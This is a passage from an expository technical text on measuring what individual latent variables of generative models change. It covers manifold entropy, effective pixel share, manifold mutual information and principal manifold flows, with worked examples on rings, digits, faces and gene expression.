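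Galperin and Köthe rescale each difference image so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This makes faint patterns visible, but it also gives a change of 0.01 in one image the same contrast as a change of 0.5 in another. The shade of an unchanged pixel also varies between images. If the differences run from −0.2 to 0.6, an unchanged pixel has a value of 0.25, but in another image it might be 0.7. Readers therefore need the two end images, which are printed alongside in the appendix, to judge how large a change is.

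### Averaging the Jacobian column

An archetype still depends on one base point. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Galperin and Köthe try to remove this dependence by averaging the Jacobian column over many latent vectors drawn from the prior:

$$\bar{J}_i = \mathbb{E}_z\,[J_i(z)]$$

The result is again a single image per latent variable. The idea comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by a linear decoder with orthogonal columns. There $J_i$ is the same at every point, so one image describes the variable's effect completely. In a nonlinear decoder, $J_i$ can vary between points, and different values can cancel in the average. For $x = \big((z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2,\; z_1 z_2\big)$, the first column is $J_1 = (z_1, z_2)$. Its average length under the prior is about 1.25, but its average is exactly $(0, 0)$, because the latent vectors $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely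 and have opposite columns.

Handwritten digits have a less extreme version of this problem. Widening a 0 brightens pixels at the sides, while widening a 1 brightens pixels near the middle, so an average over all digits mixes the two effects. Galperin and Köthe found the averaged columns useful when the data formed roughly one cluster, but very blurry for digits, which form about ten. They suggest that blur may indicate how strongly the latent manifold curves. It is a weak indicator, because a latent variable with a different but perfectly straight effect on each digit would also give a blurry average.

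The authors addressed this by averaging separately for each digit, using both the label-dependent flow and a second flow whose prior has a separate cluster for each digit. In these sharper averages, one latent variable of each model clearly changes the thickness of the stroke. Others produce sharp edges and patterns like compression artefacts, which the authors suspect come from how the dataset was prepared. These effects are too small to notice easily in generated images, and the authors credit their entropy-based measures with revealing them.

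If every column is scaled to length 1 before averaging, the length of the average measures how closely the columns' directions agree. It is 1 if they all point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the 300 leading latent variables of the face flows, the figures that Galperin and Köthe report correspond to a length of about 0.93 with the orthogonality penalty and 0.42 without it. An averaged column is therefore a fair summary of the model trained with the penalty, but a poor one of the model trained without it.

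### Gene expression

Some data can't be printed as pictures. DRVI, a generative model of single cells, outputs a list of activity levels for many genes. A row of these lists would be unreadable, and most of the numbers would reflect the base point rather than the latent variable. The traversal function in DRVI's code therefore subtracts a control.

The function first draws 100 base points near zero. The random noise in each latent variable has half that variable's standard deviation, up to a limit of 0.2. For each latent variable, the function then takes ten evenly spaced values from the variable's recorded minimum to zero and ten more from zero to its maximum. It adds each value to each base point and decodes the result. As a control, it decodes the unchanged base point with the same category labels and total gene count, then subtracts this output gene by gene.

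This leaves a table of 2,000 differences per gene for each latent variable. A gene that is highly active in every cell but doesn't respond to the variable gets a value of zero. Every gene also gets zero when the added value is zero, which happens at two of the 20 steps. The steps can differ in size below and above zero. With a minimum of −2 and a maximum of 4, steps are about 0.22 wide below zero and 0.44 wide above it.

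The code's documentation describes the difference as the pure effect of the latent variable. That is true for the chosen base points, but all 100 of them lie close to zero. If a latent variable affects certain genes only when another latent variable is large, this traversal could miss it. Base points taken from encoded cells would test for that. (The developers have since marked the function as deprecated, in favour of one that calculates interpretability scores.)

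### A path that switches between latent variables

Unlike all of these methods, the MNIST traversals mentioned in the previous section don't keep track of which latent variable is moving. Cunningham and colleagues used two flows reduced to ten latent variables, so that the decoder's outputs form a ten-dimensional manifold among the 784-pixel images. One flow was trained to favour orthogonal Jacobian columns, and the other was an ordinary flow of the same design. At each of the 500 steps of 0.02, they moved whichever latent variable had the Jacobian column of the chosen rank at that point, and they printed every 50th image.

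Following the longest column changed the digit considerably in both models. Following the fifth-longest changed it only slightly in the orthogonal flow, but in the ordinary flow it produced images similar to those from the longest column. This fits another measurement in the paper, in which most of the ordinary flow's columns pointed roughly in the direction of the largest variation in the data.

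This path need not be a coordinate line. For example, let the decoder be $x = (z_1^2/2,\; z_2)$, so that the columns have lengths $|z_1|$ and 1. Suppose the traversal starts at $z = (0.5, 0)$ and always moves the latent variable with the *second*-longest column. At first that is $z_1$, but after about 25 steps $z_1$ passes 1 and its column becomes the longest, so the remaining 475 or so steps all move $z_2$. The output moves a short way to the right, then straight up. If one prints every 50th output, the turn falls between the first two pictures, so nothing printed shows that the variable changed.

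Cunningham and colleagues note that the latent variable matching a given direction of variation can differ from place to place. Re-ranking suits their purpose, which was to see what the fifth-largest variation in the data looks like. To find out what one latent variable does, one would rank the columns once, at the base point, and then keep moving the same variable. Without switches, 500 steps of 0.02 would move it 10 units, more than the whole range from −4 to 4.

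## How much of the data does one latent variable change?

The lengths of the Jacobian columns rank the latent variables only at one base point. Galperin and Köthe proposed manifold entropy to get one number per latent variable for the whole latent space. With a standard normal prior, a latent variable's manifold entropy is a constant plus the average logarithm of the length of its Jacobian column.

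### From column length to entropy

Start with a single coordinate line, where only $z_i$ moves. The prior puts a probability of $p(z_i)\,dz$ into a short interval of width $dz$. The decoder maps this interval to a piece of curve of length $\|J_i(z)\|\,dz$, and the probability goes with it. Dividing one by the other gives the probability per unit of length:

$$q_i = \frac{p(z_i)}{\|J_i(z)\|}$$

At the origin of the ring's latent space, $p(z_i)$ is 0.40 for both variables. The density is therefore 0.40/0.44 = 0.91 along the arc and 0.40/0.05 = 8 along the segment, where the same probability is spread over a much shorter length.

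The entropy of a density is the average of its negative logarithm, so it is high when the probability lies thinly over a long stretch. Here it splits into two terms:

$$-\log q_i = -\log p(z_i) + \log\|J_i(z)\|$$

For a standard normal prior, $-\log p(z_i) = \tfrac12\log 2\pi + \tfrac12 z_i^2$. Since $z_i^2$ averages 1, the first term averages $\tfrac12(1+\log 2\pi) \approx 1.42$. The second term still depends on the coordinate line, so Galperin and Köthe average it over the other latent variables too:

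$$H_i = \tfrac12(1+\log 2\pi) + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\|J_i(z)\|\big]$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithms are natural ones. Doubling the length of a column everywhere adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

On the ring, $J_1$ has length $0.44\,(1+0.05z_2)$, whose logarithm averages −0.82, so $H_1 \approx 0.60$ nats. $J_2$ always has length 0.05, which gives $H_2 \approx -1.58$ nats. (An appendix to the 2025 paper lists values about 2.3 nats higher for the ten-ring data. A sum over all ten rings seems to have slipped into the length of each column, but it shifts every variable equally and doesn't affect the ranking.)

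The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. Its exponential, $e^{H_i}$, is easier to interpret because it is the length of the interval on which a uniform distribution would have the same entropy. This length is 1.82 for $z_1$ and 0.21 for $z_2$, somewhat shorter than the traversals from −3 to 3, which measured 2.64 and 0.30.

Changes in opposite directions do not cancel in the manifold entropy, unlike in the difference images and averaged columns of the previous section. For the decoder $x = \big((z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2,\; z_1 z_2\big)$, the averaged column was zero, but both variables have a manifold entropy of 1.48 nats. If the output retraces its path, the formula counts that path twice, as happens in this decoder when $z_2 = 0$ and $z_1$ goes from negative to positive. The formula therefore measures how far the output travels, which can exceed how far the outputs spread if the decoder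 isn't invertible.

Averaging logarithms can understate the effect of variables that matter only occasionally. Suppose one column has length 0.1 everywhere, and another has length 10 in 1% of the latent space and 0.05 in the rest. Their average logarithms are −2.30 and −2.94, so the second variable ranks lower, even though it changes the output a hundred times as strongly as the first in that 1%. A variable that adds an unusual pair of glasses to a few faces could behave this way. Averaging the squared lengths would reverse the order.

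The extreme case is a column that is exactly zero in part of the latent space. In Cunningham and colleagues' synthetic data, $z_2$ has no effect when $|z_1| < 1$, which is true for 68% of samples. The manifold entropy of $z_2$ is minus infinity, even though $z_2$ clearly changes the output elsewhere.

### PCA and the noise floor

In principal component analysis, the $i$-th column always has the length $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along the $i$-th component. The manifold entropy is then

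$$H_i = \tfrac12(1+\log 2\pi) + \tfrac12\log\lambda_i$$

and sorting by it gives the usual PCA order. A component with four times the variance of another has 0.69 nats more. For PCA, then, manifold entropy adds nothing new. Its use is that the same formula works when the columns change from point to point.

Zero nats has no special meaning, because manifold entropy depends on the scale of the data. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 raises every entropy by $\log 255 \approx 5.5$ nats and leaves the ranking unchanged. Noise of known size is a better reference than zero. Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained their face flows on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.05. A direction that contains only this noise has an entropy of −1.58 nats, the same as $z_2$ on the ring. The sorted entropies of the face flow level off near that value.

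One can use this floor to count the variables that carry more data than noise. The noise adds its own variance to every direction, so a variable carries more data than noise when its total variance is more than twice the noise variance. Its entropy is then more than 0.35 nats above the floor. Galperin and Köthe tested this rule on 32-dimensional Gaussian data with known variances. With at least 10,000 training points, the count was off by at most about one variable on average.

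The entropies describe a model's particular latent variables, which needn't match the natural directions of the data. If we rotate the ring's latent vector by 45 degrees before decoding, the samples have the same distribution, but each latent variable now changes angle and radius together. The two variables each have a manifold entropy of about 0.26 nats, so they no longer differ in importance. The sum also rises from −0.98 to 0.52 nats because the two variables now partly change the same thing, which is the subject of the next section.

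Ordinary training does not determine this rotation. When Galperin and Köthe trained a plain flow on the ten-ring data, its sorted entropies were almost equal and did not resemble the true ones. A second flow of the same design, trained with an added penalty on overlap between variables, reproduced the true values.

### Computing the average

Estimating $H_i$ takes four steps:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$ from the prior.
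2. Compute $J_i(z)$ with a Jacobian-vector product.
3. Take the logarithm of its length.
4. Repeat with new latent vectors, average the logarithms and add 1.42.

A Jacobian-vector product takes one pass through the decoder and computes both each value and how fast that value changes with $z_i$. For Kingma and Welling's digit decoder, one pass evaluates the derivative formula from the first section for all 784 pixels. Unlike the difference quotient in that section, it doesn't require choosing a small step $h$.

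One pass gives one column, so the compute needed grows with the number of latent variables studied. A vector-Jacobian product instead runs backwards through the network and gives one row, which is the effect of every latent variable on a single pixel. Galperin and Köthe mostly used rows, because they needed the full matrix anyway and a flow has as many rows as columns. Columns are the better choice for most other decoders, which have far fewer columns than rows. The Jacobian of BigGAN, a GAN that generates 256 × 256 colour photographs, has 128 columns and 196,608 rows.

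Galperin and Köthe found 100 to 1,000 latent vectors sufficient. The number needed depends on how much the column's length varies. On the ring it hardly varies, and 100 samples determine $H_1$ to about 0.005 nats. For the decoder $x = \big((z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2,\; z_1 z_2\big)$, the typical error is 0.06 nats with 100 samples and 0.02 with 1,000. If a variable acts strongly in only 1% of the latent space, 100 samples contain one such case on average and often none.

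Computing the Jacobians and entropies on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, took about 10 seconds for 1,000 MNIST-sized images and about two minutes for 64 BigGAN samples. BigGAN's latent variables with the highest manifold entropy zoomed the picture or shifted it sideways, and those with lower entropy made smaller changes. However, many of the variables had similar effects, and manifold entropy counts the shared change in full for each of them.

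A VAE's decoder outputs a distribution for each pixel, so Galperin and Köthe drop the random part and differentiate the mean image. They average over the prior, including any dead zones where no encoded image lies. If these zones are large, averaging over encoded images would be a useful check.

### Spectra of handwritten digits

The manifold entropies, sorted from highest to lowest, form a spectrum. Galperin and Köthe compared the spectra of several models trained on the EMNIST digits, a dataset related to MNIST that has more training images (240,000) of the same size.

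The first comparison uses GIN, a flow that Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe introduced in 2020. Its decoder preserves volume, and its prior has a separate Gaussian cluster with learned variances for each digit. Sorrenson and colleagues ranked the latent variables by these variances and found a sudden drop after the first 22, which made it look as if only those 22 were meaningful. Galperin and Köthe trained their own GIN and saw a similar flattening after about 20. When they sorted the same variables by manifold entropy, the spectrum declined gradually instead. They also found that some latent variables with negligible variance visibly change the image.

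The output moves by the product of how far $z_i$ typically moves and how strongly the decoder responds. Suppose one latent variable has a standard deviation of 1 and a Jacobian column of length 0.1, while another has a standard deviation of 0.05 and a column of length 20. The typical change in the output is 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, although the second has 400 times less variance. This can happen even if the decoder preserves volume, because that fixes only the combined stretch of all the variables, and individual columns can still be long or short.

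To compute manifold entropy for GIN, Galperin and Köthe multiplied each column by the standard deviation of its latent variable and then used the formula for a standard normal prior. They take the result as a warning against measures based on the encoder. The warning is clearly justified for latent variance, at least. With a learned prior, latent variance reflects only one of the two factors in that product, and with a standard normal prior, it is 1 for every variable and so can't rank them.

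The β-VAEs, by contrast, had a sharp cutoff in their spectra. With 100 latent variables and values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, every useful model had informative variables before the cutoff and nearly inert ones after it. Raising $\beta$ moved the cutoff to a smaller number of variables and increased the entropy of those that remained, as one would expect from the heavier penalty. Above about $\beta = 20$, the entropy of all 100 variables fell almost to zero and the models no longer generated anything useful. Models with 10 latent variables collapsed at about the same $\beta$. That limit is specific to these digits and this network, since Higgins and colleagues used a far larger $\beta$ on photographs.

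In the third experiment, Galperin and Köthe set the cutoff themselves, at 10, 20 or 100 latent variables of a flow. They encoded each training image, set all the other variables to zero and decoded the result. They added a penalty on the difference between the training image and the decoded one to the usual objective, so that the flow would store as much as possible in the chosen variables. As expected, the spectra bent after the first 10, 20 or 100 variables. The evidence is somewhat rough because training was unstable. The runs lasted only ten epochs, and Galperin and Köthe selected models that had not diverged.

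Even so, the same digits produced a bend at 10, at 20, at 100 and at places that depended on $\beta$, while GIN's spectrum had no sharp bend. A sharp bend is therefore poor evidence of how many factors the data have. It shows how many latent variables the model uses, which the training objective may have fixed in advance.

The network's design also matters. A Wavelet-Flow splits an image into a coarse version and successively finer details, with 49 latent variables for the coarsest part, 147 for the middle and 588 for the finest. Most of the entropy was in the 49 coarse variables, although the objective had no term encouraging this. This makes sense for digits, because the fine details of a 28 × 28 digit contain little besides the edges of the strokes.

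### Which pixels change?

A column of length 1 may stand for a faint change everywhere or a strong change in one corner. To separate these cases, Galperin and Köthe's 2026 paper uses an effective share of changed pixels. Square each of the column's $D$ entries and divide by the sum of the squares, so that entry $j$ has a share $s_j$ of the total change. The effective share is

$$\frac{1}{D}\exp\Big(-\sum_j s_j \log s_j\Big)$$

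averaged over many images. If the change falls equally on $k$ entries and the rest stay constant, the result is $k/D$. In the example of an image with three pixels, the column $(0.3, 0.3, 0)$ gives 2/3. The column $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ touches the same two pixels but has shares of 0.8 and 0.2, which amounts to 1.65 pixels out of three, or 55%. No threshold decides whether a pixel counts as changed, and doubling the whole column makes no difference. A random direction scores 48%.

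Galperin and Köthe applied this to small face photographs from the CelebA dataset. Their model, the entropy-ordered flow, is the flow from earlier sections that has a penalty on non-orthogonal columns. They compared it with an ordinary flow, a nested-dropout flow (trained to reconstruct images from a varying number of leading latent variables), PCA and four variants of the β-VAE.

| Model | Latent variables compared | Sparsest variable | Average |
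|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-ordered flow | 300 | 3% | 20% |
| The same with a tenth of the penalty | 300 | 9% | 32% |
| Ordinary flow | 300 | 37% | 41% |
| Nested-dropout flow | 300 | 30% | 40% |
| PCA | 300 | 30% | 47% |
| FactorVAE | 32 | 28% | 37% |
| β-VAE | 32 | 32% | 41% |
| β-TCVAE | 32 | 33% | 41% |
| AnnealedVAE | 32 | 36% | 43% |

Three percent of an image's 2,352 colour values is about 70 values, or about 24 pixels if all three colours change together. A pair of eyes covers roughly that many pixels in such a small image, and one of the flow's local variables changes the direction of gaze.

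The flow's 300 variables give it more chances of containing a sparse one than the VAE's 32, but this can't explain the result, because the ordinary flow and PCA also had 300 and their lowest effective shares were 37% and 30% respectively. The training objective didn't reward sparse changes either. Galperin and Köthe also ruled out the idea that the network simply favours neighbouring pixels. They shuffled the pixels of every training image in the same way, retrained the flow and put the pixels of the results back in order. The retrained flow still had a local variable for the mouth, with an effective share of 6%.

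The restriction to the 300 variables with the highest entropy matters because the sparsest of PCA's 2,352 components are directions in which the training images hardly vary, and these can concentrate on almost any few pixels. Including them would make PCA look sparser than the flow with the weaker penalty. A low share is interesting only if the variable's manifold entropy is high enough to show that it noticeably changes the images.

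The share can also be misread when an object moves. If a white square slides sideways across a black background, only the pixels at its left and right edges change at first, so the effective share is small even though the whole square moves. A sparse column may therefore correspond to a small feature or to the outline of a large, plain one.

### What counts as a large change?

Manifold entropy does not depend on how a latent variable's scale is numbered, which is an important requirement. If we replace $z_i$ by $w = 10 z_i$ and adjust the prior so that $w$ has a standard deviation of 10, each column becomes ten times shorter and the typical movement ten times longer, so their product stays the same. Manifold entropy also stays the same if we stretch some parts of the scale more than others, as long as the prior changes accordingly, because the points on the coordinate line and their probabilities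 do not change.

Rescaling the data, however, can change how the latent variables rank. Suppose two latent variables have the constant columns $(0.3, 0.3, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.5)$. Their lengths are 0.42 and 0.50, so the second variable ranks first. If we count the third pixel only half because it lies in the background, the second column's length falls to 0.25 and the order reverses. The usual calculation gives every pixel equal weight, which is also a choice, and a debatable one when half the picture is background.

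Weighting all pixels equally favours faint, widespread changes. Dimming all 784 pixels of a grey image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 2.8. Turning a pair of eyes might change six pixels by 0.5 each, a distance of only 1.2, but most viewers would notice the eyes first. The learned rankings show the same tendency. In a larger face flow that Galperin and Köthe trained on 64 × 64 pixel images, brightness and background ranked near the top, followed roughly in order by lighting, skin and hair colour, sunglasses, and the mouth and eyes. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six known factors, the colours of the floor, wall and object had high manifold entropy, while the object's size and shape fell below the cutoff.

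Pixel distance also handles movement badly. Shifting a plain white square of 10 × 10 pixels sideways by one pixel on a black background changes 20 pixels, a distance of 4.5. If the square instead has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately white and black, the same shift changes all 100 pixels in the square's original area, a distance of 10. If the striped square moves two pixels, most white stripes land where other white stripes were, and the distance drops to 4.5. A latent variable that moves a person sideways would therefore get a higher entropy for people in striped shirts, even though it does the same thing.

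One remedy is to measure distance in the activations of a network trained to recognise images. Let $h_k(x)$ be the activations of its $k$-th layer and $N_k$ their number. The length of the Jacobian column is then replaced by

$$\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\Big\|\frac{\partial h_k(g(z))}{\partial z_i}\Big\|^2}$$

which is how fast the activations change as $z_i$ moves. Dividing by $N_k$ keeps large layers from dominating. The extra computation is modest, since the Jacobian-vector product simply continues from the decoder into the second network.

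*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to find short paths through the latent space of a GAN, in order to show which visible change to an image would alter a classifier's decision. Pixel distance agrees poorly with human perception. Imperceptible changes to an image can greatly shift a standard classifier's activations, so a path that is short by that measure may end at an image that fools the classifier but looks the same to a person. The paper instead takes activations from robust networks, which are trained to resist such changes, and reports smoother transitions between images than with pixel distance or standard activations.

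This is a good reason to try the same distance in manifold entropy, but it doesn't yet show that the resulting ranking would match people's judgement, because Zaher and colleagues compared paths between images and did not rank individual latent variables. The ranking would also depend on the second network, its training images and the choice of layers, so results from studies with different networks would not be comparable. Pixel noise of equal strength in all directions would no longer give every noise variable the same entropy, and the convenient floor at −1.58 nats would be lost. Any change the second network doesn't respond to would count as no change. That may be acceptable for wallpaper behind a face, but pixel distance would be safer for a faint shadow on a medical scan.

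## Do two latent variables change the same thing?

Because manifold entropy counts a shared change in full for each latent variable, it cannot reveal duplicates. To find them, we have to compare Jacobian columns. Galperin and Köthe use the manifold mutual information, which averages over latent space a quantity that Cunningham and colleagues had defined at single points:

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\|J_i\| + \log\|J_j\| - \log \operatorname{vol}(J_i, J_j)\big]$$

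Here $\operatorname{vol}(J_i, J_j)$ is the area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two columns. For sides of given length, the area is largest when the sides are perpendicular, so the quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the columns are orthogonal everywhere.

### From an angle to nats

The area follows from the lengths and the dot product of the columns. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

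$$\operatorname{vol}(J_i,J_j)^2 = \|J_i\|^2\|J_j\|^2 - (J_i\cdot J_j)^2 = \|J_i\|^2\|J_j\|^2\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

Since $1-\cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$, the area is $\|J_i\|\,\|J_j\|\,|\sin\theta|$. The lengths cancel, which leaves

$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log|\sin\theta|\big]$$

| Angle between the columns | Overlap in nats |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0 |
| 80° | 0.02 |
| 60° | 0.14 |
| 45° | 0.35 |
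| 30° | 0.69 |
| 15° | 1.35 |
| 5° | 2.44 |
| 1° | 4.05 |

The measure stays close to zero when the columns are nearly at right angles, but grows without limit as they become parallel. In the three-pixel example, the columns $(0.3, 0.3, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ are 18 degrees apart, which gives an overlap of 1.15 nats.

Rescaling a latent variable doesn't change this measure, and neither does recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, because the lengths cancel. Zero nats therefore has a fixed meaning here, which it doesn't have for manifold entropy.

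One base point isn't enough to estimate the average overlap. In the decoder $x = (e^{z_1+z_2}, e^{-z_1+z_2})$, the coordinate lines cross at right angles when $z_1 = 0$, so the overlap at the prior mean is zero. At $z_1 = 1$ it is 1.3 nats, and the average over the prior is about 1.1 nats.

### Independent variables with overlapping effects

The name "mutual information" can mislead, because in statistics it means how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. The prior draws $z_i$ and $z_j$ independently, so their mutual information in this statistical sense is zero whatever the decoder does.

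The name comes from the densities on the latent manifolds. We already have the density along a single coordinate line, $q_i = p(z_i)/\|J_i\|$. When both variables move, they trace a surface, and the probability per unit of area is $q_{ij} = p(z_i)\,p(z_j)/\operatorname{vol}(J_i,J_j)$. Putting these into the usual formula for mutual information gives

$$\log\frac{q_{ij}}{q_i\,q_j} = \log\|J_i\| + \log\|J_j\| - \log\operatorname{vol}(J_i,J_j)$$

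The quantity we average is purely geometric and no longer includes the prior, which only determines where in latent space we take the average. A test for statistical dependence between latent variables would therefore miss two independent variables that both zoom a picture in and out.

### All latent variables at once

Checking every pair of variables can also miss a duplication. If three Jacobian columns lie in one plane, at 120 degrees to each other, each pair overlaps by only 0.14 nats, but changing two of the variables together can produce the same change as the third.

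To catch such cases, one can compare all the columns with a box. Hadamard's inequality states that the volume spanned by a set of columns is at most the product of their lengths, with equality (for nonzero columns) only if they are all orthogonal to one another. The manifold total correlation is the average logarithm of the shortfall:

$$I_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sum_i \log\|J_i\| - \log\operatorname{vol}(J_1,\dots,J_d)\Big]$$

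For the three columns in a plane, the volume is zero and the total correlation is infinite. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the same quantity under the name "IMA contrast" in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*.

The total correlation also connects the entropies of single variables to the entropy $H$ of everything the decoder generates:

$$H = \sum_i H_i - I_{\text{total}}$$

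Two flows that fit the same data perfectly have the same $H$. If one has a larger sum of manifold entropies, its total correlation is larger by the same amount. Overlap therefore inflates the entropies of the individual variables, and a ranking by manifold entropy is easier to interpret when the total correlation is small.

For a flow, the total correlation takes little extra work once the manifold entropies are known, because the likelihood calculation already gives the volume. But it doesn't show which variables overlap, so Galperin and Köthe also compute the full matrix of pairs. A flow with 784 latent variables has 306,936 pairs. Once the Jacobians were computed, calculating the matrix for 1,000 images took 78 seconds on their graphics card.

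### The ring, rotated by 45 degrees

On the original ring, the overlap is zero. The rotation by 45 degrees from the previous section replaces $z_1$ and $z_2$ by two new latent variables, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with

$$z_1 = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The data stay the same, but the traversals from the centre are different:

| Value of the moving variable | Angle when $w_1$ moves | Angle when $w_2$ moves | Radius in both cases |
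|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −53° | 53° | 0.89 |
| −1 | −18° | 18° | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 18° | −18° | 1.04 |
| 3 | 53° | −53° | 1.11 |

In each traversal, the output swings through 107 degrees while the radius changes by only 0.21, so the movement around the ring is about nine times as large as the movement outward. Someone who saw only one of the traversals, whether of $w_1$ or $w_2$, would reasonably conclude that its variable controls the angle, and would not find a variable for the radius. Changing the radius alone requires raising $w_1$ and $w_2$ together so that their effects on the angle cancel, which no traversal of a single variable does.

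The overlap measure detects the problem. Both new columns are about 0.31 long, and the coordinate lines cross at 13 degrees. Their mutual information is about 1.5 nats. Subtracting this from the sum of the two manifold entropies gives a total entropy of $0.26 + 0.26 - 1.50 = -0.98$ nats, the same as for the original ring.

Even a much smaller rotation, of 10 degrees, produces an overlap of 0.58 nats. The variable that used to set the radius now moves the output 0.076 around the ring for every 0.049 outward, so it mostly changes the angle. This happens because the angle's column is much longer than the radius's, so even a small share of it outweighs the radius's effect. If the two columns were equally long, they would stay orthogonal under any rotation, and the overlap would stay at zero despite the mixing. This is one reason why zero overlap need not make latent variables unique.

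### Principal manifold flows

Ordinary training of a flow does nothing to prevent overlap, since the two versions of the ring have the same likelihood. Cunningham and colleagues suspected that it even encourages overlap. They split the log density of a data point into the log densities along its coordinate lines plus the overlap at that point:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log q_i + \Big(\sum_i \log\|J_i\| - \log\operatorname{vol}(J_1,\dots,J_d)\Big)$$

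Training raises the left side, so they argued that the overlap on the right would not reach its minimum. This isn't conclusive, because a model can have the same sum with less overlap and higher densities along its coordinate lines.

Experiments give some support to the suspicion, though. Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, trained flows on five-dimensional data from random four-layer networks. Without a penalty, the overlap grew during training as the likelihood improved. With a penalty, the overlap hardly grew and the likelihood still improved. Their explanation is that when two columns are nearly parallel, making them more parallel raises the likelihood steeply, so this effect may dominate training. The ring shows that a perfect fit does not require overlap, so the overlap seems to result from how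 training proceeds.

Cunningham and colleagues' remedy is to minimize

$$-\log p(x) + \alpha\Big(\sum_i \log\|J_i\| - \log\operatorname{vol}(J_1,\dots,J_d)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. They call a flow whose penalty is zero at every sample a principal manifold flow. (The conference ICML published the paper as *Principal Component Flows*.)

Computing every column of the decoder's Jacobian at every training step would be slow. Each step therefore computes only the column for one randomly chosen latent variable and multiplies the logarithm of that column's length by the number of variables. On average, this equals the sum of the log lengths over all columns, and training takes only slightly longer than for an ordinary flow. For flows with a fast encoder but a slow decoder, the penalty uses the rows of the encoder's Jacobian instead, which are orthogonal exactly when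 the decoder's columns are.

The name "principal manifold flow" comes from a theorem that the coordinate lines of such a flow are its principal manifolds. Adding a little normal noise to a latent vector $z$ and decoding the results gives a small cloud of outputs around $g(z)$, with a covariance proportional to $JJ^T$. The principal components of the flow at that point are the directions of the cloud's axes, and a principal manifold is a path that follows one such axis from point to point.

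The proof is short when each latent variable has its own coordinate line. If the columns of the Jacobian $J$ are orthogonal, then $J = U\Sigma$, where $U$ has orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of the lengths of $J$'s columns. Then $JJ^T = U\Sigma^2U^T$, so each column of $J$ points along an axis of the cloud, and its length gives the cloud's width in that direction. On the original ring, the cloud is 0.44 units wide along the arc for every 0.05 units across it, and the two columns follow these axes. Rotating the latent plane leaves $JJ^T$ and the cloud unchanged, but both columns then point about 6.5 degrees away from the long axis, on opposite sides.

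Cunningham and colleagues tested the penalty on eight two-dimensional datasets, with 700,000 points for training and 300,000 for testing. They trained an ordinary flow and a principal manifold flow of the same design on each dataset. The last column below gives the constant crossing angle that would produce the ordinary flow's overlap.

| Dataset | Log-likelihood, ordinary | Log-likelihood, with penalty | Overlap, ordinary | Overlap, with penalty | Equivalent angle, ordinary |
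|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −1.60 | −1.62 | 1.60 | 0.00 | 12° |
| Circles | −3.10 | −3.12 | 1.18 | 0.00 | 18° |
| Caret | −1.89 | −1.89 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 33° |
| Swirl | −0.19 | −0.20 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 29° |
| Grid | −6.02 | −6.02 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 43° |
| Moons | −0.64 | −0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 32° |
| Pinwheel | −3.28 | −3.29 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 28° |
| Swiss roll | −4.67 | −4.68 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 15° |

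The penalty removed the overlap and lowered log-likelihood by at most 0.02 nats per point. So in two dimensions, a flow can have orthogonal coordinate lines and fit these data almost as well, but ordinary training doesn't find such a solution.

Galperin and Köthe obtained a similar result with their ten rings, which have 20 latent variables. The total correlation was 0.90 nats per variable for the ordinary flow and 0.014 for the flow with the penalty, or 18 and 0.28 nats summed over all variables. At 18 nats, the columns typically span a volume about 66 million times smaller than that of a box with the same edge lengths.

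The penalty removes duplication, but it doesn't determine which variable controls what. Galperin and Köthe also used it to train the two-moons flow in which each latent variable followed a different crescent. The variables in that flow had little overlap, but they swapped roles between the two halves of the data.

### Ten latent variables for handwritten digits

For MNIST, Cunningham and colleagues compared two flows reduced to ten latent variables, the same models as in their image traversals. A model of this kind has a Jacobian with 784 rows and ten columns, and the volume term in its likelihood normally requires all ten columns at every step. With $\alpha = 1$, the volume cancels from the objective:

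$$-\log p(z) + \log\operatorname{vol}(J_1,\dots,J_{10}) + \sum_i\log\|J_i\| - \log\operatorname{vol}(J_1,\dots,J_{10}) = -\log p(z) + \sum_i \log\|J_i\|$$

The remaining sum can again be estimated from a single column, so training needed roughly a tenth of the resources of the ordinary model. (A separate term keeps the reconstructed digits close to the originals.)

They then sorted each model's Jacobian columns by length and its principal components by size, and averaged the absolute cosine of the angle between each column and each component. In the model trained for orthogonality, the longest column mostly matched the largest component, the second-longest column the second-largest component, and so on. In the ordinary model, nearly all ten columns were most similar to the largest component. The published heat map of these similarities shows the pattern clearly but doesn't give exact values.

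The rotated ring suggests a simple explanation for the ordinary model's results. If training leaves the latent axes in an arbitrary orientation, each column is a mixture of all ten principal components. When one component is much larger than the others, it dominates nearly every mixture. The ten variables would then have similar traversals even though the model learned ten different kinds of variation.

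### The effect of the network's design

The choice of flow design can also reduce overlap. Galperin and Köthe compared two flows trained on EMNIST digits without the penalty. One resembled GLOW, a common flow design for images, and had a total correlation of about 1.9. The other was the Wavelet-Flow from the previous section, and it had about 0.5. They give no unit for these figures, but it is probably nats per latent variable, which they use for other totals.

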